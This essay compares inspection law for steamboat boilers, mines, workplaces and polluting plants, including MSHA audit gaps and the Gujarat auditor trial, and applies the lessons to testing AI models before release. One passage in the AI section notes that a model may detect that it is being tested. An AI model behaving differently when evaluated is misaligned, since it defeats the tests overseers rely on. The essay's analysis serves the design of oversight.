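# Mandatory inspection of hazardous technologies, and what it implies for testing AI systems before release

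## What an inspection law consists of, and how the first ones arose

Mandatory inspection is a legal requirement that someone examine a dangerous object or workplace, either before anyone uses it or at set intervals afterwards. Laws require it for boilers, mines, bridges, pipelines, nuclear reactors, aircraft and schools, and legislators have begun to consider it for artificial intelligence. An inspection regime combines this requirement with a standard, an inspector, a right of access and a consequence for whatever the inspector finds. The United States took two attempts, in 1838 and 1852, to build an early national regime for steamboats. The 1838 law did little to stop boilers exploding and the 1852 law did a good deal more, so the differences between them are a fair guide to what an inspection law has to contain.

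### The Steamboat Act of 1838

Steamboats on the Mississippi and the Ohio ran on sets of high-pressure iron boilers. The main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed them water, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. The water level then fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. As a result, most explosions happened at or near a dock. By early 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce had listed 272 steamboat accidents nationwide, with 1,921 deaths, 886 of them from explosions and collapsed boilers.

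The states acted before Congress. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and several others followed, but each state's law applied only to travel within that state, so it had almost no effect on long rivers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress debated the matter from 1824 but passed nothing until the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838. The explosion killed 151 people, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

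The U.S. Congress then passed its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* in July. An owner who wanted an inspection applied to the federal district judge, who appointed "skilled and competent" persons with no stake in the manufacture of engines or boilers. They had to examine the hull once a year and the boilers every six months, and to certify whether in their opinion the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The owner paid each inspector five dollars a visit. One copy of the certificate went to the customs collector, the federal officer who licensed vessels, and another hung on board. The penalty for running without a licence was $500, half of which went to the informer. The act also changed liability law by making an explosion count as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise.

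The act did not tell inspectors how to examine a boiler. Less than two years later, the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors had signed certificates without boarding the vessel, taking the master's word that all was well. It also reported that the law provided no punishment for this, not even dismissal. The five-dollar fee made matters worse. Langlois and colleagues describe it as the inspector's sole source of income, and the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent.

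Even an honest inspector could miss a dangerous defect. Boilermakers punched rivet holes in cold plates, and where the holes did not line up, forcing the rivets in caused a weakness that nobody could see from outside. The committee thought that only pressure from within would reveal it, but the law did not require a pressure test. The act's rule that crews open the safety valve at every stop even seemed harmful to the committee, because it drained the boiler faster unless somebody kept pumping. Still, the senators granted that the act had done some good.

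A proposed bill, preserved in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, would have required two disinterested witnesses to watch each inspection. This would have dealt with inspectors who never came aboard, but not with those who looked carefully and still missed a crack.

### The Steamboat Act of 1852

Congress needed to know why boilers burst before it could write a better standard. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, had used Treasury money to run experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. Its researchers disproved the popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and the findings didn't reach a wide readership until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long extracts.

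Engineers' associations lobbied for a different kind of law. They blamed explosions on untrained men working for low wages, and they wanted licensing, inspectors drawn from their own ranks, and an end to the presumption of negligence (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

The amending act that the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 gave them much of this and ran to 44 sections. Its central technical rule was the hydrostatic test. The inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps it up beyond the pressure at which the boiler will work; since water barely compresses, a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding. For high-pressure boilers the act fixed the ratio of test pressure to working pressure at 165 to 110, or 1.5. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch plate, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors rated every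 other high-pressure boiler by its strength relative to that one. (The stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is pressure times diameter divided by twice the thickness, so a wider boiler of the same plate has to run at a lower pressure.)

Manufacturers had to stamp boiler plates with their name, the quality of the iron and the place of manufacture. Engineers and pilots needed a licence and had to renew it each year. An engineer who failed to point out defects to the inspectors lost his licence.

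The rules for inspectors changed just as much. Each listed port got one inspector of hulls and one of boilers, on salaries from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York, with nine supervising inspectors above them. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year, depending on tonnage, but the money went to the customs collector, so no inspector's income depended on pleasing a particular owner. An inspector who took any other fee lost his office, and one who wilfully signed a false certificate could get six months in prison.

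Inspectors who refused a certificate had to give written reasons, and no other board could inspect the vessel until the owner had resolved their objections. The owner could appeal to a supervising inspector. Between annual inspections, the local board had to check arriving and departing boats often enough to detect neglect. The customs collector could not issue papers to a passenger steamer without satisfactory evidence that it complied with the whole act.

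Enforcement started unevenly. According to Bernhardt, the Louisville inspectors certified 72 vessels and licensed 263 engineers and assistants in their first three months. In New York, the law had been in force since March 1853, but that July the Scientific American article *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that most boats were still not ready and that the inspectors had been "too free and easy" with owners. The inspectors replied that they were short of staff.

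### What the two acts did to explosions

A supporter of the new law claimed, in a letter that Scientific American published as *The New Steamboat Law*, that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the first seven months of 1853. He had campaigned for the act, but deaths did fall that year. The yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues compiled for the western rivers work out at 16 explosions and 238 deaths in 1852, and 5 explosions and 10 deaths in 1853. Deaths rose to 114 in 1854. A few large disasters account for most of the deaths in any one year, so a fair test of the law needs many years of data.

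Their series runs from 1825 to 1860. They regressed the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles on a time trend, the average age of the fleet, a measure of crowding and a variable that switches on in 1853. The coefficient on the 1853 variable was −1.05 for explosions and −1.76 for deaths, which means roughly 65 per cent fewer explosions and 83 per cent fewer deaths than the other factors would predict. A matching variable for the 1838 act was never statistically significant. When they started the 1853 variable in 1848 or 1850 instead, the effect vanished, as expected if something really changed around 1852.

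Boilers had been getting safer all along, however. The yearly rates averaged about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2.3 in 1853–60, so most of the absolute fall came before the second act. Langlois and colleagues also projected the earlier trend forward. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. On these numbers, the act quickly brought the boats to a level of safety they were approaching anyway.

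It is less certain how much of that was due to inspection. The paper is a first draft with 36 yearly observations and no comparison group. Feed pumps that ran independently of the drive shaft, better water gauges and the institute's findings all spread in the years just before 1852. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the hydrostatic test, which is plausible, but the test arrived together with licensing, salaries and stamped plates, so comparing the years before 1853 with the years from 1853 on cannot separate the effects. They also suggest that federally funded research may have mattered more than the regulation did.

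I think the best reading of the data is that the first act had no measurable effect and the second had a large one. Bernhardt rejects the familiar account that the first act failed and the second solved the problem, pointing to the long decline in accidents. But his evidence is Denault's own statistical work, so it adds no independent support, and a steady decline is compatible with an extra drop after 1852.

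### Britain without a state inspectorate

Britain, by contrast, left the inspection of stationary boilers, which drove mills and factories, to private bodies. Parliament regulated boilers on passenger steamships and locomotives but not stationary ones, although recorded explosions killed 486 people in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, by the historian Bartrip, traces how private inspection developed. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester whose members paid a subscription for each boiler and received regular inspections and written advice. One of his stated aims was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies soon competed with the association by offering inspection along with a policy.

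The inspected boilers had a good safety record, but they were a minority. An insurer estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers were under inspection in 1870, out of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 in use. Witnesses at the time suspected that the firms that paid for inspection were the careful ones. If so, the good record was partly due to those firms' own care rather than to inspection.

A parliamentary committee considered compulsory inspection in 1870 and 1871 and rejected it. Its members thought preventable explosions were too rare to justify it, and feared that owners would take less care once an official had approved their boilers. The American act of 1852 offered an answer to the second worry by keeping owners liable for injuries that resulted from breaking the rules or from known defects, even if they held a certificate. The committee was also not disinterested, since its chairman sat on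 the committee of the Manchester association. When Parliament did legislate, in 1882, it required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade to investigate them, but still did not require inspection.

Deaths still fell, from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 in 1885. Bartrip lists mild steel, better construction, private inspection and new employers' liability among the possible causes, and does not claim to separate their effects. The British case is therefore weak evidence that a country needs state inspectors to make its boilers safer, but much stronger evidence that voluntary inspection misses most boilers, probably including the worst.

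### The parts of a regime

Every inspection regime has seven parts. The duty is someone's obligation to have an examination made. The covered list is the regulator's list of the sites or systems the duty applies to. The standard defines a pass, and the inspector judges the object against it. Access is the inspector's right to reach the object and see it properly. The finding is the recorded result, and the consequence is what legally follows from it.

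| Part | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 | British associations and insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Owner must obtain certificates | Owner must obtain a certificate and comply with the whole act | None |
| Covered list | Steam vessels carrying goods or passengers | Passenger steamers, except ferries, tugs and small canal boats | Boilers of members and policyholders |
| Standard | Inspector's opinion | Rules on plates, valves and water level; pressure test | Inspecting body's own judgement |
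| Inspector | Judge's appointee, paid by the owner | Salaried federal officer | Employee of the association or insurer |
| Access | At the owner's request | Yearly, plus visits to boats in port | When the client agrees |
| Finding | Certificate of opinion | Sworn certificate, or written reasons for refusal | Advisory report |
| Consequence | Loss of licence; $500 penalty | No papers; repair orders; penalties | Loss of insurance at most |

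Inspection before use finds bad design and workmanship, while periodic inspection finds corrosion, wear and neglect. The inspector has the most leverage before use, when the owner most wants permission. The 1852 act required both kinds of inspection for boilers, and modern mine laws rely heavily on repeated visits.

An inspection regime can also have the inspector examine either the object or the owner's records. For a boiler, the inspector can do a pressure test, which is an inspection of the object, or read the owner's log of his own pressure tests, which is an audit. An audit is cheaper and covers a longer period, but it is reliable only if the log is accurate and complete.

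The steamboat and factory cases between them contain five points at which a regime can fail:

1. The inspection is not made. The certificates that inspectors signed from the shore are the plainest example, and a shortage of staff can have the same result.
2. The inspector is not independent. An inspector who lives on fees from the owners he examines has a reason to be agreeable.
3. The inspector does not see real conditions. British mill owners disliked stopping production, so insurers sometimes had to settle for looking at the outside of a boiler. Some users put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, which an inspector would see only if they were there on the day.
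4. The fault is present and the inspector does not detect it, as with the hidden weakness around a rivet.
5. The inspector finds the fault and nobody corrects it. The chairman of one British insurer told Parliament that his company could refuse to renew a policy but could not condemn a boiler, and that some boilers it had disowned went on working, at times with disastrous results.

Success in one part of an inspection law does not make up for failure in another. Even a perfect pressure test, for example, does not make a boat safer if no inspector boards it to carry out the test.

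### AI models as objects of inspection

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical parameters that a developer has fitted to large amounts of data, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model a set of tasks or situations and score its responses. Deployment means putting the model to use, and it is external when customers get the model and internal when only the developer's own staff and systems use it. Evaluating a model before deployment is the counterpart of testing a boiler before its first use, and an AI inspection law would need the same seven parts. The comparison is weakest at the fourth point of failure. Iron plates respond to pressure in the same way whether or not an inspector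 is watching, but a model's responses depend on its input, and some inputs may let it detect that it is being tested.

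## Deciding what must be inspected and how often

Once a legislature requires inspections, someone has to decide which sites must be inspected and how often. A statute can fix the number of visits, engineers can calculate an interval from how fast a fault grows, or an agency can send its inspectors where it expects the most harm. American law uses a fixed number of visits for mines, intervals based on fault growth for aircraft structures, and priority by risk for most other workplaces.

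### A number in the statute

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act) requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to inspect every underground mine completely at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice. Compliance with a rule like this is easy to check by comparing a list of mines with a list of inspections. To follow it, the agency needs no data on which mines are dangerous, and it may not skip a mine because the owner complains or the location is inconvenient. If the agency falls short of the required number of inspections, it has a clear argument for more money.

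The drawback is that a careful mine gets as many routine visits as a careless one. According to WKYU's *'It's scary times' mine safety experts warn* (2025), inspectors can barely keep up with these visits, which they call the "twos and fours", much less go after the worst operators. Congress partly accounted for differences in danger by requiring extra visits to gassy mines. A mine that releases more than a million cubic feet of methane in a day must get a spot inspection at least every five working days, so the fixed number of visits in mining is a minimum.

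Regulators can also set how often a firm tests its own workplace. Mine operators currently have to sample the air every quarter for silica dust, which health researchers regard as the leading cause of the rise in black lung disease in central Appalachia. In November 2026 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) proposed to let them sample as often as they judge necessary, according to WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026). MSHA argues that operators have the experience to decide this and that some miners are unlikely to be exposed at all. But operators find out whether miners are exposed by sampling, and the proposal would let the party that pays for the tests decide how often to do them. MSHA expects the reduced air and medical testing to save operators $28.7 million a year.

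The proposal would also stop MSHA from fining a company based on the company's own samples. MSHA could issue a fine only when samples from its own inspections were at least 21 per cent over the legal limit, so those inspections would matter more than they do now.

### An interval derived from the growth of the fault

An aircraft's metal skin and frame develop small fatigue cracks as the cabin pressurises and the wings flex on each flight. Engineers can predict how fast a crack will grow, so they can schedule inspections after it becomes detectable and before the part breaks. The American airworthiness rule for large aeroplanes, section 25.571 of the federal aviation regulations, has taken this approach since 1978. It requires the manufacturer to analyse how damage grows and to set the inspections needed to prevent a catastrophic failure. Operators must then carry out those inspections.

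The usual starting point for the calculation is the Paris law, named after the engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of the crack and N is the number of load cycles (roughly, flights). C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material, and m is often between 3 and 4 for aluminium alloys. ΔK measures how strongly each cycle loads the tip of the crack. It is proportional to the range of stress in the part times the square root of the crack's length, so a crack grows faster as it gets longer.

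If m is 4, the number of flights between the detectable length and the critical length is proportional to 1/(detectable length) − 1/(critical length). If an inspector can find a crack of 2 millimetres and the part breaks at 50, the expression comes to 0.48. With an instrument that can find a crack of 1 millimetre, it comes to 0.98. The number of flights roughly doubles, so the airline could inspect half as often and still check each crack the same number of times. If heavier use raises the stress by 10 per cent, the number of flights falls by about a third, because the crack grows 1.46 times as fast (1.1 to the fourth power).

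This method gives the best-justified schedule of the three, but it only works for faults that grow gradually and leave signs. A British mill owner could create a hazard in a minute by putting bricks on a safety valve. In a coal mine, gas can build up or a roof can loosen within a shift, which is why American law also makes operators examine underground coal mines before each shift. If a hazard lasts for one week before it kills someone, a brief quarterly inspection has only a one in thirteen chance of falling in that week. Scheduled visits can reduce such hazards mainly by changing how owners behave between visits, an effect that trials of workplace inspection have tried to measure.

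### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a fault is detectable for six years before it causes a failure, and each inspection finds it with probability 0.6. (Researchers estimate this probability by having inspectors search for faults whose locations the researchers already know.) Inspecting every two years gives three looks at the fault, and the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. Inspecting every three years gives two looks and a 16 per cent chance of missing it. Inspecting every four years gives two looks at half of all faults and one look at the other half, so the average chance of missing a fault is 28 per cent.

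If the fault grows twice as fast as the engineers assumed, it is detectable for only three years instead of six, and inspecting every two years misses it 28 per cent of the time, up from 6.4 per cent. This is a good reason to inspect more often than the best estimate of growth would suggest.

The calculation also assumes that every inspection takes place. If inspectors skip one inspection in ten at random, each scheduled inspection finds the fault with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the chance that all three miss it is 0.46 cubed, or about 9.7 per cent. If they skip the same tenth of sites every time, the overall chance rises to 15.8 per cent, because those sites are never inspected and the others still have a 6.4 per cent chance of a miss. In either case, an agency would report that it had completed 90 per cent of its inspections.

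Finally, the inspections have to be independent of each other. Suppose that a quarter of faults are undetectable by the inspection method, and that each inspection has an 80 per cent chance of finding any one of the others. A single inspection still finds 60 per cent of all faults, as before. But three inspections now miss 25.6 per cent, and further inspections can't bring that below 25 per cent.

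| Interval | Every inspection made | One inspection in ten skipped at random | One site in ten never inspected | A quarter of faults undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 40% | 46% | 46% | 40% |
| 3 years | 16% | 21.2% | 24.4% | 28% |
| 2 years | 6.4% | 9.7% | 15.8% | 25.6% |
| 1 year | 0.4% | 0.9% | 10.4% | 25.0% |

More frequent inspection therefore helps catch problems that earlier inspections missed by chance, but it does little about problems missed for a systematic reason. If the method cannot detect some kinds of problem, the money is better spent on a different method, and if some sites are never inspected, it is better spent on inspecting them.

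### Priority by risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most private American workplaces outside mining, but federal law does not require it to inspect most of them on any schedule. Complaints and serious injuries trigger inspections, and OSHA also targets some high-risk industries, according to WTOP News' *OSHA has 6 inspectors to keep 60,000 West Virginia workplaces safe* (2026). One of its programmes uses the injury figures that employers submit to choose individual workplaces to inspect.

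OSHA has too few inspectors to visit every workplace regularly, so it makes sense to send them to foundries and chemical plants before offices. Its six inspectors in West Virginia cover roughly 60,000 workplaces, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, calculated that they would need about 186 years to visit each one once. Nationally, the number of federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to figures quoted by the workplace-safety writer Barab (2026). AIHA (2026), an association of occupational-health specialists, reports that there is about one inspector for every 84,000 workers, even including those the states employ.

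But an agency can only rank sites by what it knows, and past injuries and complaints predict falls and cuts much better than they predict rare explosions. In April 2026 a chemical reaction killed two workers at Ames Goldsmith Catalyst Refiners, near Charleston. OSHA had cited the plant for violations in 2018 and, WTOP News found, had not inspected it again before the accident.

The best-known case is the West Fertilizer Company, which stored and sold fertiliser in West, Texas. On 17 April 2013 a fire there set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders, and injured more than 260. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985.

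Other regulators had fined the company more recently, the Environmental Protection Agency in 2006 and the federal agency for pipelines and hazardous materials in 2012, but both cases were about its ammonia, not its ammonium nitrate. OSHA's main rule for preventing chemical disasters and the Environmental Protection Agency's equivalent each cover a list of chemicals, and neither list included ammonium nitrate. The company kept the ammonium nitrate in wooden bins in a wooden building without sprinklers, which an inspector could have seen in a few minutes. Federal fire investigators concluded in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately. An inspection would not have prevented arson, but it might have led the company to stop storing the fertiliser in wooden bins.

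Reserving some visits for workplaces chosen at random would not have helped much. If OSHA's West Virginia office set aside 30 of its roughly 300 inspections a year for random visits, each workplace would have one chance in 2,000 of getting one in any year. A better remedy is to keep a separate list of sites that hold enough dangerous material to kill people beyond their boundaries, and to inspect those sites at a fixed interval, however few injuries they report.

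### How the mine agency missed its number

A fixed interval is useful only if the agency keeps to it. The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has audited MSHA several times to check whether it makes the inspections the Mine Act requires.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Underground Coal Mine Inspection Mandate Not Fulfilled Due to Resource Limitations* (2007) found that the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) missed 147 required inspections in fiscal year 2006, at 107 of the country's 731 underground coal mines. Those 107 mines employed about 7,500 miners. Of the missed inspections, 125 were in southern West Virginia. If every mine had needed four inspections that year, MSHA would have missed 5 per cent nationally and 19 per cent in southern West Virginia.

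The auditors blamed a shrinking inspectorate while mining was growing, and managers who had not matched inspectors to districts or tracked whether inspections were completed. They also found problems with inspections that did take place. MSHA had made all seven required inspections at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah in the two fiscal years up to the fatal accidents there in August 2007, but a supervisor had judged one incomplete and unsatisfactory, and the inspector on another had dated some forms about four months before the inspection began.

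The head of MSHA disputed some of the results and argued that inspectors should spend their limited time on hazards rather than paperwork. That priority is reasonable, but without the paperwork nobody could tell whether inspectors had looked for the hazards. MSHA hired more than 270 trainees and rotated inspectors into districts that were short of them. In October 2007 it began a "100 Percent Plan" to complete every required inspection.

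The MSHA branch responsible for metal and nonmetal mines, which include quarries and gravel pits, reported a shortfall in inspections every year from 1977 to 2007, then full completion from 2008 to 2010. Department of Labor OIG's *MSHA Must More Consistently Determine the Number of Required Inspections* (2011) attributes part of this change to how MSHA counted inspections. Inspectors arrive unannounced, and many small mines work irregularly, so inspectors sometimes find nobody there. MSHA recorded this as a visit to an idle mine, and under its counting rules the visit could cancel the required inspection. In fiscal 2010, 732 mines where people had worked during the year got one of these visits and no regular inspection.

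The number of required inspections was also uncertain, because it depended on how each district classified its mines. The North Central district classified a mine that reported 13,527 hours of work in the year as "intermittent", which required one inspection. A southeastern mine with 12,797 hours was classified as "active", which required two. The OIG found no evidence that individual inspectors or supervisors had manipulated the classifications. MSHA agreed with all the recommendations and promised to report attempted inspections separately.

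A decade later the practice continued. MSHA reported 100 per cent completion for fiscal 2019 and 2020 and 99.71 per cent for 2021. Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2023) estimates that 1,589 required inspections did not take place between fiscal 2018 and 2021, at 1,154 mines. The estimate has two parts:

- In 991 cases MSHA's own records showed no inspection. It had missed 9 outright and cancelled the other 982 because an inspector had found the mine idle.
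- In 598 cases MSHA had recorded a complete inspection, but the inspector had charged no time to it, no time on site, or less than an hour. Inspections at these mines often took between 8 and 40 hours, so the auditors concluded that most of these were probably idle visits with the wrong code.

The figure of 1,589 is equivalent to only about 2 per cent of the 78,598 inspections that the audit covered. The auditors regarded it as a minimum because more than 9,000 mines had changed classification and could not be tested. The gaps were again concentrated. Inspectors found 176 mines idle at each year's visit, so those mines went two or more years in a row without a full inspection. MSHA lost many inspection days to the pandemic, but that can't explain a counting rule that auditors had criticised in 2011.

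MSHA's leaders and the department's lawyers replied that a visit to an idle mine is an attempted inspection and can stand in for a real one. Some wasted trips are inevitable because the law forbids inspectors to announce their visits, but the miners later return to a mine that nobody has checked. The auditors suggested that MSHA require at least two or three failed visits before it drops an inspection. MSHA generally agreed with their recommendations but denied that it used activity codes to eliminate inspection requirements.

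The classifications were a bigger weakness. The Mine Act does not exempt mines from inspection based on their operating status, but MSHA had created seven statuses, four of which require no inspections. At the start of the audit, only about 12,000 of the roughly 89,000 mines in its records were due for any. Most of the rest really were abandoned, but 57 mines listed as abandoned had reported more than 195,000 hours of work over the four years, and mines in the exempt statuses had reported 92 accidents or injuries, some fatal.

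*Urgent Concerns for Miner Safety and Health* (Department of Labor OIG, 2024) found that the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had never made a mandatory inspection in American Samoa, Guam or the Northern Mariana Islands, where it had 51 mines on record. MSHA staff visited 33 of them in 2016 to give advice and wrote about 1,050 hazard notices, which carried no penalty and required no follow-up. A senior official said that MSHA then decided to leave the mines listed as "new", meaning that work had not begun, until it had the money to inspect them. Ten of the mines listed as "new" had reported a combined 1.7 million hours of work. In December 2023, staff changed the status of 46 mines to "abandoned" without visiting any of them.

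For fiscal 2023 MSHA again reported that it had completed 100 per cent of its inspections. The OIG pointed out that this also hurt the agency, because a lower figure would have supported a request for funds. The auditors found that only two of the budget requests for fiscal 2014 to 2025 asked for money to inspect these territories.

Christopher Williamson, who then headed MSHA, replied that as far as he could recall, he had learned of the problem only in 2024. He had asked for money in the fiscal 2026 budget. He warned that inspections in the territories could not begin immediately and might take resources from other required work. He added that even in the continental United States, MSHA often doesn't know about a mine until somebody reports it.

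MSHA calculated its completion rate by dividing the number of inspections it counted by the number it considered due, so it controlled both figures. The auditors found the missing inspections by comparing MSHA's records with other sources, such as the working hours mines report and the time inspectors log. A law could require this comparison every year. It could also require a public list of every site, with its classification and the date of its last full inspection, because a single percentage is much easier to get wrong or manipulate.

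### Audits and staffing in 2025 and 2026

MSHA planned to start inspecting mines in the Pacific territories in fiscal 2027. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, criticised this plan in July 2025, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog validates whistleblower allegation that safety agency failed to inspect mines* (2025). The Office's senior counsel did not accept lack of funds as a reasonable excuse, because Congress relies on MSHA's public figures when it sets the budget and MSHA had never corrected them.

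In early 2025 about 120 employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), or 7 per cent of its full-time staff, accepted an offer to resign, and the Trump administration withdrew job offers to another 90 people, according to union figures that WKYU reported. Investigators had already found MSHA short of staff after the Upper Big Branch explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration has asked for 1,590 full-time positions at MSHA, down from 1,635, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, which expects regular inspections to continue. The proposed budget is $348.2 million, down from $387.8 million, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets*. Congress may not agree, as it rejected most of the administration's earlier proposed cuts.

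If the cuts go through, the law will still require the same number of inspections, so MSHA will have to save time elsewhere. It could do less targeted work at the worst mines or spend less time on each inspection, and neither would lower the reported completion rate.

In January 2026 the OIG still listed completing mandatory inspections among MSHA's main challenges, Safety+Health reported. It again criticised the cancelled inspections at the 176 mines, according to AIHA's *OIG to Audit Mine Rescue Response, Workplace Violence Efforts* (2026). By May 2026 the OIG had closed its recommendation that MSHA report idle visits openly each year, but its recommendation to revise the counting rules remained open. The Department of Labor OIG (2026) audit of MSHA covered mine emergencies, not completed inspections, so the figure of 1,589, for a period ending in 2021, appears to be the latest independent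 national count.

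## Choosing who inspects and who pays

An agency that is short of inspectors can hire more, let a company's own employees inspect on its behalf, or require the company to hire an outside firm. Like the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who lived on owners' fees, an outside firm has a conflict of interest because the company it inspects pays it. The company usually chooses the firm as well. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much such conflicts affect pollution audits. The cases of a French implant maker, a Brazilian dam and the Boeing 737 MAX suggest that they also matter where faults are harder to measure.

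### Government inspectors, company delegates and outside firms

Government inspectors depend least on the companies they inspect. As under the steamboat act of 1852, no company pays them directly or can replace an inspector who finds too many problems. They can still be lenient or overworked, as the steamboat inspectors in New York and the mine inspectors at MSHA showed. The public budget covers the cost. Agencies often pay specialists less than industry does, so they struggle to recruit people who understand new technology. Someone hurt because of a careless government inspection often finds it hard to win damages from the state.

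Company delegates are employees who make official findings on the agency's behalf. They know the product better than any outsider, and they cost the agency very little. But their employer decides their pay and promotion. Delegation also gives an injured person no one new to sue, because the company is already liable for its own product.

Third-party inspectors are private firms that examine a site or product to satisfy a legal duty. They see many clients' plants, so they can gain wide experience, and they can usually expand faster than a government agency. The client normally chooses and pays them. In principle, the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to be strict, and victims may still be able to collect damages from them when the client has gone bankrupt. The British boiler insurers had a more direct reason to be strict, since they paid out when a boiler they had inspected blew up.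 An inspector that doesn't insure what it inspects loses money over a bad inspection only if a court holds it liable or clients stop trusting it.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, when the state's High Court introduced the scheme to make up for weak government inspection. A private auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

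The scheme's rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The Board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

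Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, on new terms for two years and left the other 240 on the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
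- A common pool, instead of the plant, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made back-checks: they returned unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and repeated 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

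Back-checking one reading in five is a strong deterrent. If the back-checks fall at random on one visit in five, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has only an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of avoiding every back-check. The bonus formula was easier to game because it averaged overstatements and understatements together. An auditor could offset a low figure for one pollutant with a high figure for another.

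Near the end of the second year, the researchers also commissioned back-checks at plants on the old terms, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates in chimney gas, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19 per cent. If plants had clustered just under the limit because they were complying as cheaply as possible, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

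| Measure | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that auditors placed just under the particulate limit | 73% | 39% |
| Plants that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Average audit reading minus back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent, although some auditors on the new terms still shaded their results.

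Duflo and colleagues tested whether the new terms had simply attracted more honest firms by comparing each audit firm with itself. They could do this because 15 of the 34 firms working in the second year had plants on both sets of terms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant on the new terms. This difference also makes it unlikely that auditors improved just because they had more money, since a richer firm could have done better work everywhere. When the researchers measured the same firms against the back-checks, the improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

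Plants on the new terms also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants about six months after the last audit. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

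The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old terms account for part of it. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers had evidence that the extreme readings were real.

The trial tested all four changes as one package, and its sample was too small to test each separately, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or bonuses. Some weaker evidence suggests that the bonuses had an effect. Reported pollution at plants on the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but this comparison depends on assumptions about how pollution was already changing. Back-checks may also work by themselves, since an audit firm reported more accurately at plants on the old terms after one of its clients had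 received a back-check.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and without random assignment, plants would keep seeking lenient auditors. This is plausible, but it is an economic argument that the trial did not test.

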